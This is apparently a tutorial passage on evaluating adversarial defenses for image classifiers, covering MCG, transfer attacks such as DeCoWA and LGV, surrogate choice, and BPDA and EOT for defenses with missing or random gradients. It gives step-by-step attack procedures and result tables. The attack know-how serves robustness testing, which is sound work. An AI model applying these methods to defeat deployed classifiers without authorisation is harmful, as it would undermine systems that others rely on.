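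Tuning the surrogate on the target's past outputs raised MCG's first-attempt success rate only slightly, from 57.9% to 60.1% against ResNet-18 and from 70.4% to 71.3% against VGG-16. Meta-training mattered much more. A flow model trained only to imitate PGD perturbations, with no meta-training or tuning, reached 35.2% and 46.1%. Most of MCG's first-attempt success therefore comes from what it learned on the surrogate, and most of the later gain comes from the attack that runs after it.

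"We tested the defense with MCG" can describe very different tests, depending on whether a query attack follows MCG and which one. On the undefended ResNet-18, MCG without queries leaves 42.1% of the images correctly classified, while MCG followed by Square leaves none. The choice of follow-up attack also matters on a defended model. Against FastAdv, MCG succeeded on 23.5% of images when followed by NES and on 92.4% when followed by Square.

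The two modes also test different parts of a defense. AAA and DLD alter scores but keep labels, so they can make a large difference against Square but have no effect on MCG without queries, which doesn't use scores. By contrast, adversarial training in these experiments weakened the transferred perturbations but barely protected against Square at ε = 0.05.

An evaluation that uses MCG should name the mode, the surrogate and its training data, the follow-up attack and both budgets. If the attack uses feedback, the evaluation should also state whether the surrogate kept learning from one image to the next. If it did, later attacks could use information from earlier images, so testing the images in a different order or in smaller batches could change the result.

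## Transfer attacks: DeCoW and the role of the surrogate model

A transfer attack, such as MCG without a follow-up query attack, uses neither the target's gradients nor its outputs, so its success depends heavily on the surrogate model. The DeCoWA attack uses an image warp, Deformation-Constrained Warping (DeCoW), to produce perturbations that fool more models.

### Why a perturbation for one model can fool another

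Suppose the attacker takes one full-sized step along the surrogate's gradient, moving every color value by ε. To a first approximation, the target's loss rises by

ε · Σ sign(sᵢ) · tᵢ,

where sᵢ and tᵢ are the entries of the surrogate's and the target's gradients. Entries with the same sign in both models raise the target's loss, and the others lower it. If the target's entries are all the same size and the signs agree on a share q of them, the rise is 2q − 1 times what the target's own gradient would have achieved. Two unrelated gradients agree on about half the signs, which gives no rise at all.

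In the CIFAR-10 example from the background section, a budget of 8/255 raised the loss by 0.96, and a rise of 0.57 was enough to flip the label. A transferred perturbation would reach 0.57 if the signs agreed on about 80% of the values. At 16/255, about 65% would be enough.

Researchers have proposed at least ten theories of why models agree this much. Djilani and colleagues list several. One is that models trained on the same task learn similar decision boundaries. Another is that they rely on the same faint patterns, which predict the label but are invisible to people. Several theories could be true at once.

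The agreement is only partial, though. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2025) mapped which parts of an image influence a network's decision in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability via Component-Wise Transformation*. For a picture of a snake, ResNet-18 relied on the belly, while the Swin transformer relied on the head and tail, so a perturbation that disrupts the belly may have little effect on Swin.

In *Boosting Adversarial Transferability across Model Genus by Deformation-Constrained Warping*, Lin, Luo and colleagues (2024) looked for a general difference between convolutional networks and vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and combine information across all of them. When they blurred more and more patches, ResNet-50 lost accuracy quickly, while the transformer DeiT-B held up. When they filled the image with one small patch of the original, ResNet-50 did better. They concluded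 that convolutional networks depend more on local detail, which makes transferring attacks between the two kinds of network especially difficult.

### Overfitting to the surrogate

Optimizing harder on the surrogate can make transfer worse. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, compared more than a hundred transfer attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images, with ε = 16/255 and usually a ResNet-50 surrogate. One of them, I-FGSM, is essentially PGD without the random start. It fooled ResNet-50 on 99.6% of the images but a vision transformer, ViT, on only 7.5%. FGSM, which takes a single step, fooled ResNet-50 much less often and ViT more often. I-FGSM's later steps apparently exploited details of ResNet-50's loss that other networks don't share.

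One remedy is momentum, which makes each step depend on all the gradients so far:

g ← μ · g + ∇ₓL / ‖∇ₓL‖₁.

The attack then moves each value according to the sign of g. Dividing by the ℓ1 norm gives every gradient the same weight, and μ is usually 1, so g is a running total. If one value's normalized entries are 0.3, 0.2 and −0.1 in three successive steps, the totals are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4. The third total is still positive, so the attack raises the value again, although the third gradient alone would have lowered it. Directions that persist across steps are more likely to reflect something other models share.

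Another remedy is input transformation, in which the attacker randomly alters the current image before computing the gradient. The Diverse Input Method (DIM), for instance, resizes and pads the image. The resulting gradients do little to strengthen a perturbation that works only when the pixels line up exactly with the surrogate's filters. TI-DIM, the attack that exposed a weakness in the MART variant of Tang and Zhang's purifier, combines DIM with gradient smoothing.

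The table gives the share of images that each network misclassified in Wang and colleagues' tests, in percent.

| Attack computed on ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 49.2 | 54.6 | 11.9 |
| I-FGSM, ten steps | 99.6 | 36.5 | 7.5 |
| I-FGSM with momentum | 99.9 | 57.9 | 14.5 |
| Momentum and random resizing (DIM) | 98.7 | 71.0 | 27.5 |
| Momentum and warping (DeCoWA) | 92.6 | 98.7 | 59.8 |

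Of the four iterative attacks, DeCoWA is the weakest on the surrogate but by far the strongest on the other two networks. It is therefore a poor substitute for PGD when the evaluator has the target's weights.

### How DeCoWA works

Lin, Luo and colleagues reasoned that earlier transformations mostly changed an image's overall size, position or brightness. They wanted one that varied local shapes and outlines, so that the surrogate would have to rely on the features it shares with transformers. Each iteration of DeCoWA runs as follows:

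1. Place nine control points on the current image.
2. Shift each point by a small random amount. Write ξ for the list of shifts.
3. Warp the image with thin-plate splines, which move the control points to their new positions and displace everything between them as smoothly as possible.
4. Compute the surrogate's loss on the warped image and adjust the shifts to lower it: ξ̂ = ξ − β · ∇_ξ L, with β = 0.02.
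5. Warp the image again with the adjusted shifts and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the unwarped image.
6. Do this for 15 random warps and average the 15 gradients.
7. Add the average to the momentum term, move every value by 1.6 levels according to the sign, and project the result back into the budget.

The attack repeats this for 10 iterations with ε = 16/255. Each warp needs one gradient for the shifts and another for the image, so attacking one image takes about 300 gradient computations, all on the attacker's surrogate, compared with 10 for plain I-FGSM.

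Step 4 is the "constrained" part of the name. A random warp can distort an object beyond recognition, and gradients computed on the result say little about the object. The surrogate's loss is low when the network still recognizes the true class, so lowering the loss steers the warp toward versions in which the content survives. The whole attack approximates the objective

max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of [ min over ξ of L(S(T(x + δ; ξ)), y) ],

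where S is the surrogate and T is the warp. The inner minimum has another effect once the image has become adversarial. Lowering the loss then also means looking for a warp that undoes the attack, so the perturbation has to keep working under warps that favor the correct label.

The attacker warps the image only to compute gradients. The gradient passes back through the warp to the original pixel positions, and the attacker submits the unwarped image x + δ, with every color value within 16 levels of the original. This makes DeCoWA an ℓ∞ attack, unlike StAdv, whose final image is warped. Testing a defense against DeCoWA therefore doesn't measure its robustness to warping.

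### DeCoWA's results and the effect of the surrogate

Lin, Luo and colleagues computed attacks on two convolutional networks and tested them on eight vision transformers. The table gives the transformers' mean accuracy in percent, where lower accuracy means a stronger attack. Admix blends in small portions of other images, and S²IM randomly alters the image's frequencies. All the attacks use momentum.

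| Attack | Inception v3 surrogate | ResNet-50 surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.69 | 93.69 |
| DIM | 61.86 | 48.23 |
| Admix | 53.34 | 36.21 |
| S²IM | 48.62 | 28.84 |
| DeCoWA | 33.97 | 21.99 |

DeCoWA was the strongest attack with either surrogate, but changing the surrogate mattered about as much as changing the attack. S²IM computed on ResNet-50 left the transformers with lower accuracy than DeCoWA computed on Inception v3. As expected, attacks transferred more easily to other convolutional networks, four of which averaged 15.7% accuracy under DeCoWA from Inception v3 and 6.0% from ResNet-50.

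Attackers can also improve a surrogate. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, computing the perturbation on four convolutional networks at once raised the momentum attack's success rate against ViT from 14.5% to 32.2%. A method called DRA instead fine-tunes the surrogate so that its gradients better reflect how the images of each class are distributed. Attacks computed on a ResNet-50 fine-tuned this way fooled ViT on 75.3% of the images, a higher success rate than DeCoWA's with an ordinary ResNet-50.

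Newer transformations have outperformed DeCoWA as well. *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Liang, Cao and Xiao, 2026) alters each image as if the viewer had moved. From a ResNet-50 surrogate, its best version averaged 85.5% success across eight networks, including the surrogate, while DeCoWA averaged 77.2%. Against a transformer called ConViT, success was 13.7% without any transformation, 37.5% with plain thin-plate splines alone and 49.3% with changes of perspective alone. Liang and colleagues suspect that very flexible warps disturb the gradient's direction. DeCoWA itself scored 41.1% against ConViT, which suggests that most of its benefit comes from the warping itself and less from adjusting the shifts, although the settings may have differed.

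Results for the same attack also vary between papers. Lin, Luo and colleagues found that DeCoWA with ResNet-50 as the surrogate left a ConViT network with 30.3% accuracy. The network therefore failed on almost 70% of the images, far more than the 41.1% that Liang and colleagues measured with the same budget. The two teams may have used different network versions or image sizes. Wang and colleagues warn that newer published weights for the ResNet family are more robust than the old ones, so the name "ResNet-50" doesn't fully identify a model.

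### Adversarially trained targets

All of DeCoWA's targets above were undefended. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani and colleagues tested other transfer attacks, with a perturbation budget of 4/255, on defended ImageNet models. One of the strongest was LGV (Large Geometric Vicinity), which trains the surrogate further at a high learning rate and saves many versions of it. LGV computes the perturbation on all of these versions so that the result doesn't depend on one set of weights.

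LGV fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 on 87.39% of images and an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on 2.17%. The difference in network size doesn't explain the drop, because a similar drop occurred between two ResNet-50 networks. LGV's success rate was 90.11% on the ordinary one, while Djilani and colleagues report both 1.33% and 2.92% for the adversarially trained one.

White-box AutoAttack fooled the defended ResNet-18 on 50.53% of images, compared with 2.17% for LGV at the same budget. An evaluator who ran only LGV would have missed more than 95% of the vulnerable images.

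Djilani and colleagues explain that ordinary networks share many weaknesses and that adversarial training removes them. An ordinary surrogate gives no information about the weaknesses that remain.

### What robust surrogates changed

An attacker can choose an adversarially trained surrogate instead. Djilani and colleagues repeated their attacks with a robust WideResNet-101-2 in place of an ordinary network of the same architecture. Each table cell gives the success rate in percent, first with the ordinary surrogate and then with the robust one. The Ghost method attacks randomly altered versions of the surrogate.

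| Attack | Ordinary ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained ResNet-18 | Adversarially trained Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 51.62 → 15.96 | 0.98 → 12.44 | 0.51 → 8.94 |
| Random resizing | 65.95 → 15.28 | 1.51 → 13.83 | 0.88 → 8.72 |
| Ghost | 49.36 → 17.95 | 1.13 → 14.15 | 0.53 → 8.16 |
| LGV | 87.39 → 81.34 | 2.17 → 2.78 | 1.10 → 1.57 |

For the first three attacks, the robust surrogate made attacks on the defended targets 9 to 18 times as successful and attacks on the undefended target much less successful. Gradient measurements on 1,000 images fit this pattern. The gradients of robust targets were closer in direction to those of robust surrogates than to those of ordinary ones, even when the two robust networks had very different architectures and sizes.

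LGV's results barely changed because its extra training destroyed the surrogate's robustness. Djilani and colleagues found 0% robust accuracy in all ten of the saved versions they checked, whereas ten Ghost versions of the same network averaged 51.54%. An evaluator who wants a robust surrogate should measure its robustness after any such modification.

The choice of surrogate can change which of two defenses looks better. One leading defense combines a robust network with an ordinary one. With an ordinary surrogate, the momentum attack fooled this combination on 2.0% of images and Swin-L on 0.51%, so Swin-L looked about four times safer. With the robust surrogate, the rates were 7.59% and 8.94%, so the combination looked safer. Ordinary surrogates probably do well against the combination because they resemble its ordinary half.

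Even with a well-matched surrogate, transfer attacks reveal only part of the defended model's vulnerability. The best transfer result in the table against the defended ResNet-18 is 14.15%, less than a third of AutoAttack's 50.53%.

### Why passing a transfer test is weak evidence

A transfer attack can fail because the target is robust or because the perturbation didn't suit the target, and the score alone can't show which. Wang and colleagues also ran their attacks against five defenses, and the results show how much measured robustness can depend on the choice of attack. HGD is a trained denoiser, NRP is a trained purifier, and randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the majority vote. OPS is an attack that needs more computation because it samples many transformations and small random perturbations. All three attacks used a ResNet-50 surrogate with ε = 16/255,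 and the figures are the percentage of images misclassified.

| Defense | I-FGSM | DeCoWA | OPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 39.7 | 50.5 | 60.9 |
| HGD | 5.9 | 90.1 | 98.1 |
| Randomized smoothing | 26.2 | 43.1 | 69.4 |
| NRP | 42.3 | 77.5 | 92.5 |
| DiffPure | 8.7 | 41.3 | 88.9 |

HGD appears to be the best of the five defenses when tested with I-FGSM, but it is the worst against OPS. A designer who tested DiffPure only with I-FGSM could have reported that it stopped more than 90% of attacks, but OPS causes errors on 88.9% of the images with the same budget and surrogate.

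Adversarial training moves the other way, from second worst to best. Most of its 39.7% probably comes from images that the model gets wrong without any attack, since Wang and colleagues count every misclassified image as a success and even weak attacks score about 40% against this model. However, OPS isn't the worst case for it, since DRA's fine-tuned surrogate raised its error rate to 70.8%.

A defense that fails a transfer test within its claimed budget is not robust at that budget, whichever model the attack images came from. A transfer attack can also reveal gradient masking, as Square can, by succeeding where white-box PGD failed at the same budget.

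Targeted transfer attacks fail far more often than untargeted ones. With 300 iterations, DeCoWA made ViT give a chosen wrong label on 7.2% of images and made DiffPure do so on 0.1%. A defense tested only against targeted transfer attacks will therefore look strong almost regardless of what it does.

### How the surrogate sets the access level

The same attack can be a gray-box or a black-box test, depending on the model it uses to compute gradients. If a purifier protects a ResNet-50, computing DeCoWA's gradients on that ResNet-50 without the purifier is a gray-box test, and computing them on Inception v3 is a black-box test.

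| Model used to compute the attack | Access level |
|---|---|
| The complete defended system | White-box |
| The target's own classifier, without the defense | Gray-box |
| A separately trained network with the target's architecture | Black-box, though some papers call it gray-box |
| A network with a different architecture | Black-box |

The gray-box and black-box versions are both called transfer attacks, but their success rates can differ greatly. I-FGSM computed on ResNet-50 fooled ResNet-50 on 99.6% of images and ViT on 7.5%. If a purifier in front of ViT keeps 90% accuracy on those images, it has done almost nothing, because ViT alone would have classified most of them correctly. The same accuracy on images computed on ViT would mean that the purifier repaired most of them. A report on a black-box test should therefore also give the attack's success rate against the undefended target.

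Even a gray-box result provides little evidence of how well a defense works against attackers who know about it. Djilani and colleagues cite an earlier study in which attacks that ignored a preprocessor became about seven times less effective, while attacks designed to account for it overcame it easily.

The surrogate's training data matters too. In most of these experiments, the surrogate and the target classify the same ImageNet categories and were probably trained on the same images. A real attacker may not have the target's data. MCG saved far fewer queries when Yin and colleagues trained the surrogate and the target on different classes. Lin, Luo and colleagues leave attacks with differently trained surrogates to future work. An outside attacker may therefore succeed less often than published results suggest, even when those results come from surrogates and targets with different architectures.

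### Comparing results at different budgets

Papers that propose transfer attacks usually allow perturbations of up to 16/255 on ImageNet, as the DeCoWA paper does, while robustness benchmarks usually allow up to 4/255. Djilani and colleagues ran several attacks at three perturbation budgets against an ordinary ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one. The figures are success rates in percent. The universal perturbation is a single pattern that the attacker adds to every image.

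| Attack | Ordinary, 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | Robust, 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal perturbation | 8.89 | 25.70 | 70.78 | 0.98 | 2.37 | 9.93 |
| Momentum | 57.77 | 77.33 | 88.79 | 1.53 | 3.53 | 10.52 |
| Random resizing | 71.31 | 87.07 | 94.55 | 1.94 | 4.18 | 12.11 |
| LGV | 90.11 | 98.07 | 99.66 | 1.33 | 5.25 | 15.16 |

Random resizing beats plain momentum at every budget, but comparing resizing at 4/255 (71.31%) with momentum at 16/255 (88.79%) would suggest the opposite. The universal perturbation has little effect at 4/255 but fools the ordinary network on most images at 16/255.

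The 21.99% accuracy under DeCoWA and LGV's 2.17% success rate don't show which attack is stronger, because they measure different things and come from tests with different budgets and defenses. Djilani and colleagues didn't test DeCoWA. To test a defense reported as robust at 4/255 or 8/255, an evaluator has to rerun DeCoWA at that budget and scale the step size to match.

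## BPDA and EOT: attacking defenses whose gradients are missing or random

A white-box attack follows the gradient through the whole defended system, but some defenses leave no useful gradient. The standard ways to recover one are Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), for components without a usable derivative, and Expectation over Transformation (EOT), for random components. Each supplies only a gradient, which the attacker then uses in a complete attack such as PGD or CW.

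### Three kinds of obfuscated gradients

Athalye and colleagues, who introduced BPDA, use the term "obfuscated gradients" for gradient masking that a defense's design necessarily causes, rather than masking that a network learns during training. They describe three kinds of obfuscated gradients.

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong. If a defense rounds every color value to the nearest tenth, a tiny change to the input usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere and doesn't exist where the rounded value jumps. JPEG compression causes the same problem because it also rounds. Numerical errors can shatter gradients even when every operation is mathematically differentiable.

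Randomized defenses have stochastic gradients. If a defense crops each image at random, the gradient may point in a different direction from one crop to the next, so a step based on a single crop may not help against the others.

Vanishing or exploding gradients come from long chains of computation, such as a purifier that runs a neural network many times in a row. If each of 100 steps shrinks the gradient by 10%, less than 0.003% of it remains. If each step enlarges it by 10%, it grows almost 14,000-fold.

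A single defense can cause all three problems. For example, a designer could put JPEG compression in front of a diffusion purifier, which adds random noise and then runs a long chain of denoising steps.

### How BPDA works

Let P be the preprocessing defense and f the classifier, and write z = P(x) for the processed image. By the chain rule, the gradient the attacker wants is

∇ₓ L(f(P(x)), y) = J_P(x)ᵀ · ∇_z L(f(z), y), evaluated at z = P(x).

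The first factor, J_P(x), is the matrix of the defense's derivatives, the rates at which each output value changes with each input value. The second is the classifier's gradient, which usually causes no problem. If P rounds its input, J_P(x) is all zeros, and so is the product.

BPDA keeps the real defense in the forward pass, so z is the image the classifier would actually receive. In the backward pass, it replaces J_P with the derivatives of a differentiable stand-in that behaves like P. If the defense barely changes its input, the simplest stand-in is the identity function, which returns x unchanged. Its derivative matrix is the identity matrix, so the formula becomes

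∇ₓ L(f(P(x)), y) ≈ ∇_z L(f(z), y), evaluated at z = P(x).

The attacker runs the image through the defense, computes the classifier's gradient at the result and applies that gradient to the unprocessed image. As *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) points out, this ignores any effect of the purification on the gradient.

For example, a system might round two inputs, x₁ and x₂, to the nearest 0.1 and compute the score x₁ − 2x₂ + 0.2 from the rounded values. A positive score means a correct classification. At the starting point (0.50, 0.30), the score is 0.1 and the true gradient is zero, so PGD can't move. Identity BPDA skips the rounding in the backward pass and gets the gradient (1, −2). To lower the score, the attacker reduces x₁ and raises x₂ by 0.02 per step.

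| Step | Inputs | Rounded inputs | Real score | Score without rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.50, 0.30) | (0.5, 0.3) | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 1 | (0.48, 0.32) | (0.5, 0.3) | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| 2 | (0.46, 0.34) | (0.5, 0.3) | 0.1 | −0.02 |
| 3 | (0.44, 0.36) | (0.4, 0.4) | −0.2 | −0.08 |

The first two steps don't change the real score, but they bring both inputs closer to a rounding threshold, and the third step crosses it. BPDA works here because the rounded value roughly tracks its input over large changes, even though it stays constant over small ones.

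With a budget below 0.05, the attack would fail because no permitted change reaches a threshold from this starting point. Rounding protects this input against very small changes, but it would not protect an input that starts next to a threshold.

### Why the real defense must run forward

An attack can fail against the real system if the attacker replaces the defense with the stand-in in both directions and attacks the resulting smooth system. In the last column of the table, the score without rounding drops below zero at step 2. The attacker would stop there and submit (0.46, 0.34), which the real system still classifies correctly.

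With a neural network, the steps also point in a less accurate direction, because the classifier's gradient differs from point to point and the attacker would compute it at x, while the classifier receives P(x). If the stand-in is the identity, the attack becomes a gray-box attack on the classifier without P. Athalye and colleagues tested replacing the component in both the forward and backward passes against two defenses. It was completely ineffective against one and many times less effective than BPDA against the other.

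For the same reason, the forward pass has to include every decision the defense makes. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) tests a system that first decides whether a recording needs purification. The attack runs that decision along with the purifier, because a recording the system chooses not to purify reaches the classifier unaltered.

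### Choosing a stand-in

Some components don't return an image, so the identity isn't a suitable approximation for them. Thermometer encoding, for instance, turns each color value into a row of zeros and ones. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000, because it exceeds the first six thresholds. For the backward pass, Athalye and colleagues replaced each jump from 0 to 1 with a ramp that starts at the same threshold.

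An attacker can also train a neural network to imitate the component. This can work much worse than using the identity, even though it sounds more accurate. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner, 2022) compared the options on Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT), a defense that applies a random series of image transformations. The tests used images from ten ImageNet classes, a budget of 16/255 and 40 steps of PGD with EOT. The table gives the remaining accuracy in percent, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

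| Gradient of the transformations | All 26 transformations | Only the 21 differentiable ones |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | not available | 26.06 |
| Exact where possible, trained stand-ins elsewhere | 25.24 | not needed |
| Identity | 36.49 | 41.25 |
| Trained stand-ins for most, identity for a few | 52.32 | 65.28 |

The defense looked more than twice as robust when the attack used the trained stand-ins as when it used exact gradients. Sitawarin and colleagues suggest several reasons. Each output pixel of a stand-in network could depend only on input pixels within about 11 positions, while cropping a 224 × 224 image can move pixels much farther. The networks had also trained on untransformed images, but during the attack most of them received images already altered by other transformations. Because the backward pass goes through several stand-ins in a row, one bad approximation can ruin the whole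 gradient.

Räber and colleagues got similarly disappointing results when they trained a network to imitate a diffusion purifier. The experiment took about 2,000 GPU hours, and they didn't pursue it further. The purifier's output varied visibly from run to run on the same image, and a network that gives one fixed output per image can't reproduce that variation.

The comparison on BaRT supports using BPDA only for the parts of a defense that need it. Lin and colleagues, who test purifiers for AI agents that read web pages, compute exact gradients through their diffusion models and use BPDA only for JPEG compression. When a stand-in is unavoidable, the attack usually needs more iterations because each step is only roughly right. Hoang and colleagues therefore run identity BPDA for up to 200 steps.

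### How EOT works

A random defense draws some values r for each image, such as the position of a crop. The attacker doesn't know which values will come up, so they look for an image with a high loss on average over r. Suppose the defense picks one of three crops with equal probability. The expected loss is (L₁ + L₂ + L₃)/3, and its gradient is (∇L₁ + ∇L₂ + ∇L₃)/3, because the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives. The same exchange works for a continuous distribution if the loss is smooth enough and the distribution doesn't depend on x:

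∇ₓ E[L(x; r)] = E[∇ₓ L(x; r)] ≈ (1/k) Σ ∇ₓ L(x; rᵢ).

The attacker usually can't compute the expectation exactly, so they draw k sets of random values, compute the gradient for each and average them. They need fresh draws at every step. Athalye and colleagues examined one evaluation that used a small, fixed set of random patterns and found that the attack had overfitted to that set. If the attacker knows the random seed, as in one of Hoang and colleagues' tests, the defense is deterministic and EOT is unnecessary.

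The number of draws needed depends on how noisy the gradient is. Suppose one entry of the gradient has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 across draws, and is roughly normally distributed. The average of k draws then has a standard deviation of 0.5/√k. With one draw, the entry has the right sign about 58% of the time. With 10 draws this rises to 74%, and with 100 draws to 98%.

If all the entries are like this one, the 2q − 1 rule from the section on transfer attacks applies, where q is the share of correct signs. A PGD step then raises the loss by 16% as much as a step using the exact gradient with one draw, 47% as much with 10 draws and 95% as much with 100.

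The attacker can also use the same computation for more steps with fewer draws each, since random errors partly cancel across steps. Too few draws can therefore slow an attack without stopping it. An evaluator who also limits the number of steps may judge a defense robust when the attack only needed more steps.

### Why a defense may need both methods

EOT alone fails if the defense is both random and non-differentiable, because swapping the gradient and the expectation requires a smooth loss. Suppose a defense adds uniform random noise between −0.05 and 0.05 to a color value, then rounds to the nearest 0.1. An input of 0.52 becomes 0.5 with probability 80% and 0.6 with probability 20%, so the average output is 0.52. In general, the average output equals the input, so its slope is 1. But the slope on every draw is zero, so averaging the slopes gives zero no matter how many draws are used.

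Identity BPDA uses a slope of 1 on each draw, which here is exactly the slope of the average. In this example the noise makes the defense easier to attack because it smooths out the jumps.

### The combined attack, step by step

Hill, Mitchell and Zhu (2020), in *Stochastic Security*, describe the combination of BPDA and EOT in detail. Their purifier takes 1,500 small steps, each of which uses a neural network to make the image more natural and then adds noise. The attack on one CIFAR-10 image, with a budget of 8/255, runs as follows:

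1. Check that the system classifies the unaltered image correctly when it averages over 150 purified copies.
2. Start from a random point within the budget.
3. Purify the current image k = 15 times with fresh noise, giving the copies z₁ to z₁₅.
4. Run the classifier on each copy, average the logits and compute the loss from the average.
5. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to each purified copy, and average the 15 gradients.
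6. If the averaged logits give a wrong label, purify the current image 150 more times. If the average over these copies is also wrong, record a success and stop.
7. Otherwise, apply the averaged gradient to the unpurified image in a PGD step of 2/255, project the result back into the budget and return to step 3, for up to 50 PGD steps.

The gradient in step 5 is

(1/k) Σₕ ∇_{zₕ} L( (1/k) Σⱼ f(zⱼ), y ), where each zₕ is a fresh purification of x.

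Backpropagation stops at the purified copies zₕ. Identity BPDA passes the gradients there back to the input as if purification were the identity function, and the sums over draws implement EOT. The factor 1/k outside the loss does not affect the attack, because PGD uses only the gradient's direction.

Step 6 separates adversarial examples from errors caused by random sampling. Hill and colleagues saw many images whose label varied with about 10 copies but was consistently correct with 150. They define the defense as the average over infinitely many purifications, so an error due to a small sample shouldn't count against it. Running all 150 copies at every step would take far too much computation, so they use 15 as a screen. Athalye and colleagues handled the same problem in two random defenses by counting an attack as successful only if the system erred 10 times out of 10.

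### Averaging logits or averaging losses

The formula above averages the logits and then computes one loss. The version Sitawarin and colleagues use as their baseline computes a loss for each draw and averages the losses. The two versions can give very different gradients.

Suppose there are two classes and two random draws. The true class leads by 6 logits on the first draw and trails by 2 on the second. Averaging the logits gives it a lead of 2, so a system that does this classifies the image correctly. Cross-entropy weights each draw's gradient by the probability the network gives to the wrong class, which is 0.0025 on the first draw and 0.88 on the second. Averaging the losses therefore gives 99.7% of the weight to the second draw, which is already misclassified. Averaging the logits first gives both draws the same weight, so the attack also works to reduce the true class's large lead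 on the first draw.

The imbalance is reversed in a targeted attack that minimizes the target's cross-entropy. Each draw's weight is proportional to one minus the probability the network gives the target, so draws not yet classified as the target count most.

In Sitawarin and colleagues' untargeted tests of four options, averaging the losses was the weakest and had the noisiest gradients. Averaging the softmax probabilities before computing cross-entropy did better, and averaging the logits did best, with either cross-entropy or the margin loss from the CW attack. The margin loss also has a gradient that is correct on average even with few draws. Cross-entropy of averaged logits is slightly biased, because a curved function of an average differs from the average of the function.

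### The cost

The cost of the combined attack for one image that survives is about

restarts × steps × draws × (one run of the defense + one forward and backward pass of the classifier).

Hill and colleagues used 5 restarts of 50 steps, with 15 draws per step, or 3,750 runs of the defense. Each run takes 1,500 network evaluations, so a single image can require 5.6 million network evaluations, not counting the checks in step 6. Testing the whole CIFAR-10 test set once took about two and a half days on four graphics cards. For comparison, 20-step PGD on an undefended network needs 20 forward and backward passes per image.

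Newer evaluations use similar settings or ones that need less computation. *TARO* (2026), which proposes a diffusion purifier, also uses 50 steps and 15 draws. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification* uses only 20 steps and 8 draws on 240 recordings to keep the computation manageable. It also leaves one rival purifier out of this test because that purifier needs three diffusion passes per run.

Such limits are understandable, but they can make a slow defense look more robust than it is. Athalye and colleagues argue that a defense isn't more robust just because an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one.

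### Reparameterization

Athalye and colleagues propose a different remedy for vanishing and exploding gradients. Suppose a defense P runs a long optimization to move each image to the nearest one that a generative model can produce. Differentiating through all those steps gives useless gradients. The attacker instead writes the image as x = h(z), where h is differentiable and P leaves its outputs alone:

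P(h(z)) = h(z) for every z.

The system outputs f(h(z)) on such an image, so the attacker can adjust z by ordinary gradient descent without differentiating through P.

They worked this out for Defense-GAN, a purifier whose generator G turns a list of numbers z into an image of a digit. The attack minimizes

‖G(z) − x‖₂² + c · ℓ(G(z)),

where ℓ is low when the classifier makes an error. The first term keeps the generated image close to the original, as in CW. The gradient passes through the generator only once, so it neither vanishes nor explodes.

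The method depends on P leaving h(z) unchanged. Defense-GAN's search is imperfect and moved the adversarial images away from where the attack had put them. The attack would have defeated an ideal version of the defense but failed against the actual one, so Athalye and colleagues used BPDA instead, with partial success.

### Too few draws and noisy gradients

The error from using too few draws can be large. *DRIFT* (2025) reports tests of a random defense with 5, 10 and 20 draws per step. Going from 5 to 20 draws lowered accuracy by 5.82 percentage points at a budget of 1/255 and by about 19 points at 4/255 and 8/255. At 8/255, going from 10 to 20 draws still lowered accuracy by 6.34 points, so even 20 draws may not have been enough.

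The number of draws needed varies by defense. Hill and colleagues found that their attack stopped getting stronger at 20 to 30 draws, more than the 15 they used for their main result. Athalye and colleagues found 10 sufficient for a defense that randomly switches off parts of a network. Sharad and colleagues tested three random defenses and found that BPDA and EOT attacks needed more iterations or larger perturbations when randomness was added, but still worked. The only reliable approach is to increase the number of draws until the defense's accuracy stops falling.

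Besides taking more draws, an attacker can deal with noise by changing the loss, the gradients and the momentum. Sitawarin and colleagues built a random defense from differentiable transformations and tuned it for maximum robustness. On the ten-class ImageNet subset, the baseline EOT attack left 70.79% accuracy and their best attack left 6.34%, although both had exact gradients. The best attack used the margin loss on averaged logits, gave more weight to gradients that pass through the network's shortcut connections, and combined several momentum terms with different memory lengths. Accuracy fell only to 51% without momentum, and to 23% with the combined momentum but without the other two changes. The best attack also needed more than a thousand iterations before accuracy began to level off.

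AutoAttack did even worse than the baseline on this defense, leaving 85.46% accuracy with 10 draws per gradient. Its component attacks usually stop at the first wrong label, before finding an image that the defense reliably misclassifies.

### Defenses far from the identity

Identity BPDA assumes that the defense leaves the attacker's changes mostly intact. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* tests which purifiers satisfy this assumption by comparing clean images before and after purification. Blurring filters and JPEG largely preserve image structure. Diffusion purifiers make stronger, structured changes even to clean images because they partly regenerate them. The classifier's gradient at the regenerated image is then a poor guide to how the attacker should change the original.

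The identity approximation can fail even when a purifier's output looks almost the same as its input. For example, an ideal purifier would return the clean image x for every permitted x + δ. Its output would always be within the budget of its input, but it wouldn't change at all when δ changes. Under the identity approximation, it would change by as much as δ does. The approximation has to match how the output responds to changes in the input, and a similar-looking output doesn't guarantee that.

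The mismatch also weakens the attack in less extreme cases. Suppose the attacker can add a fine pattern, which raises the classifier's loss at a rate of 5, or a coarse one, which raises it at a rate of 1. The purifier lets through 2% of the fine pattern and 90% of the coarse one, so the real rates are 0.1 and 0.9. Identity BPDA ignores the purifier and puts most of an ℓ2 budget into the fine pattern. To a first approximation, the loss then rises only 30% as much as it would with the exact gradient. Every step has the same bias, so neither more iterations nor more random draws help.

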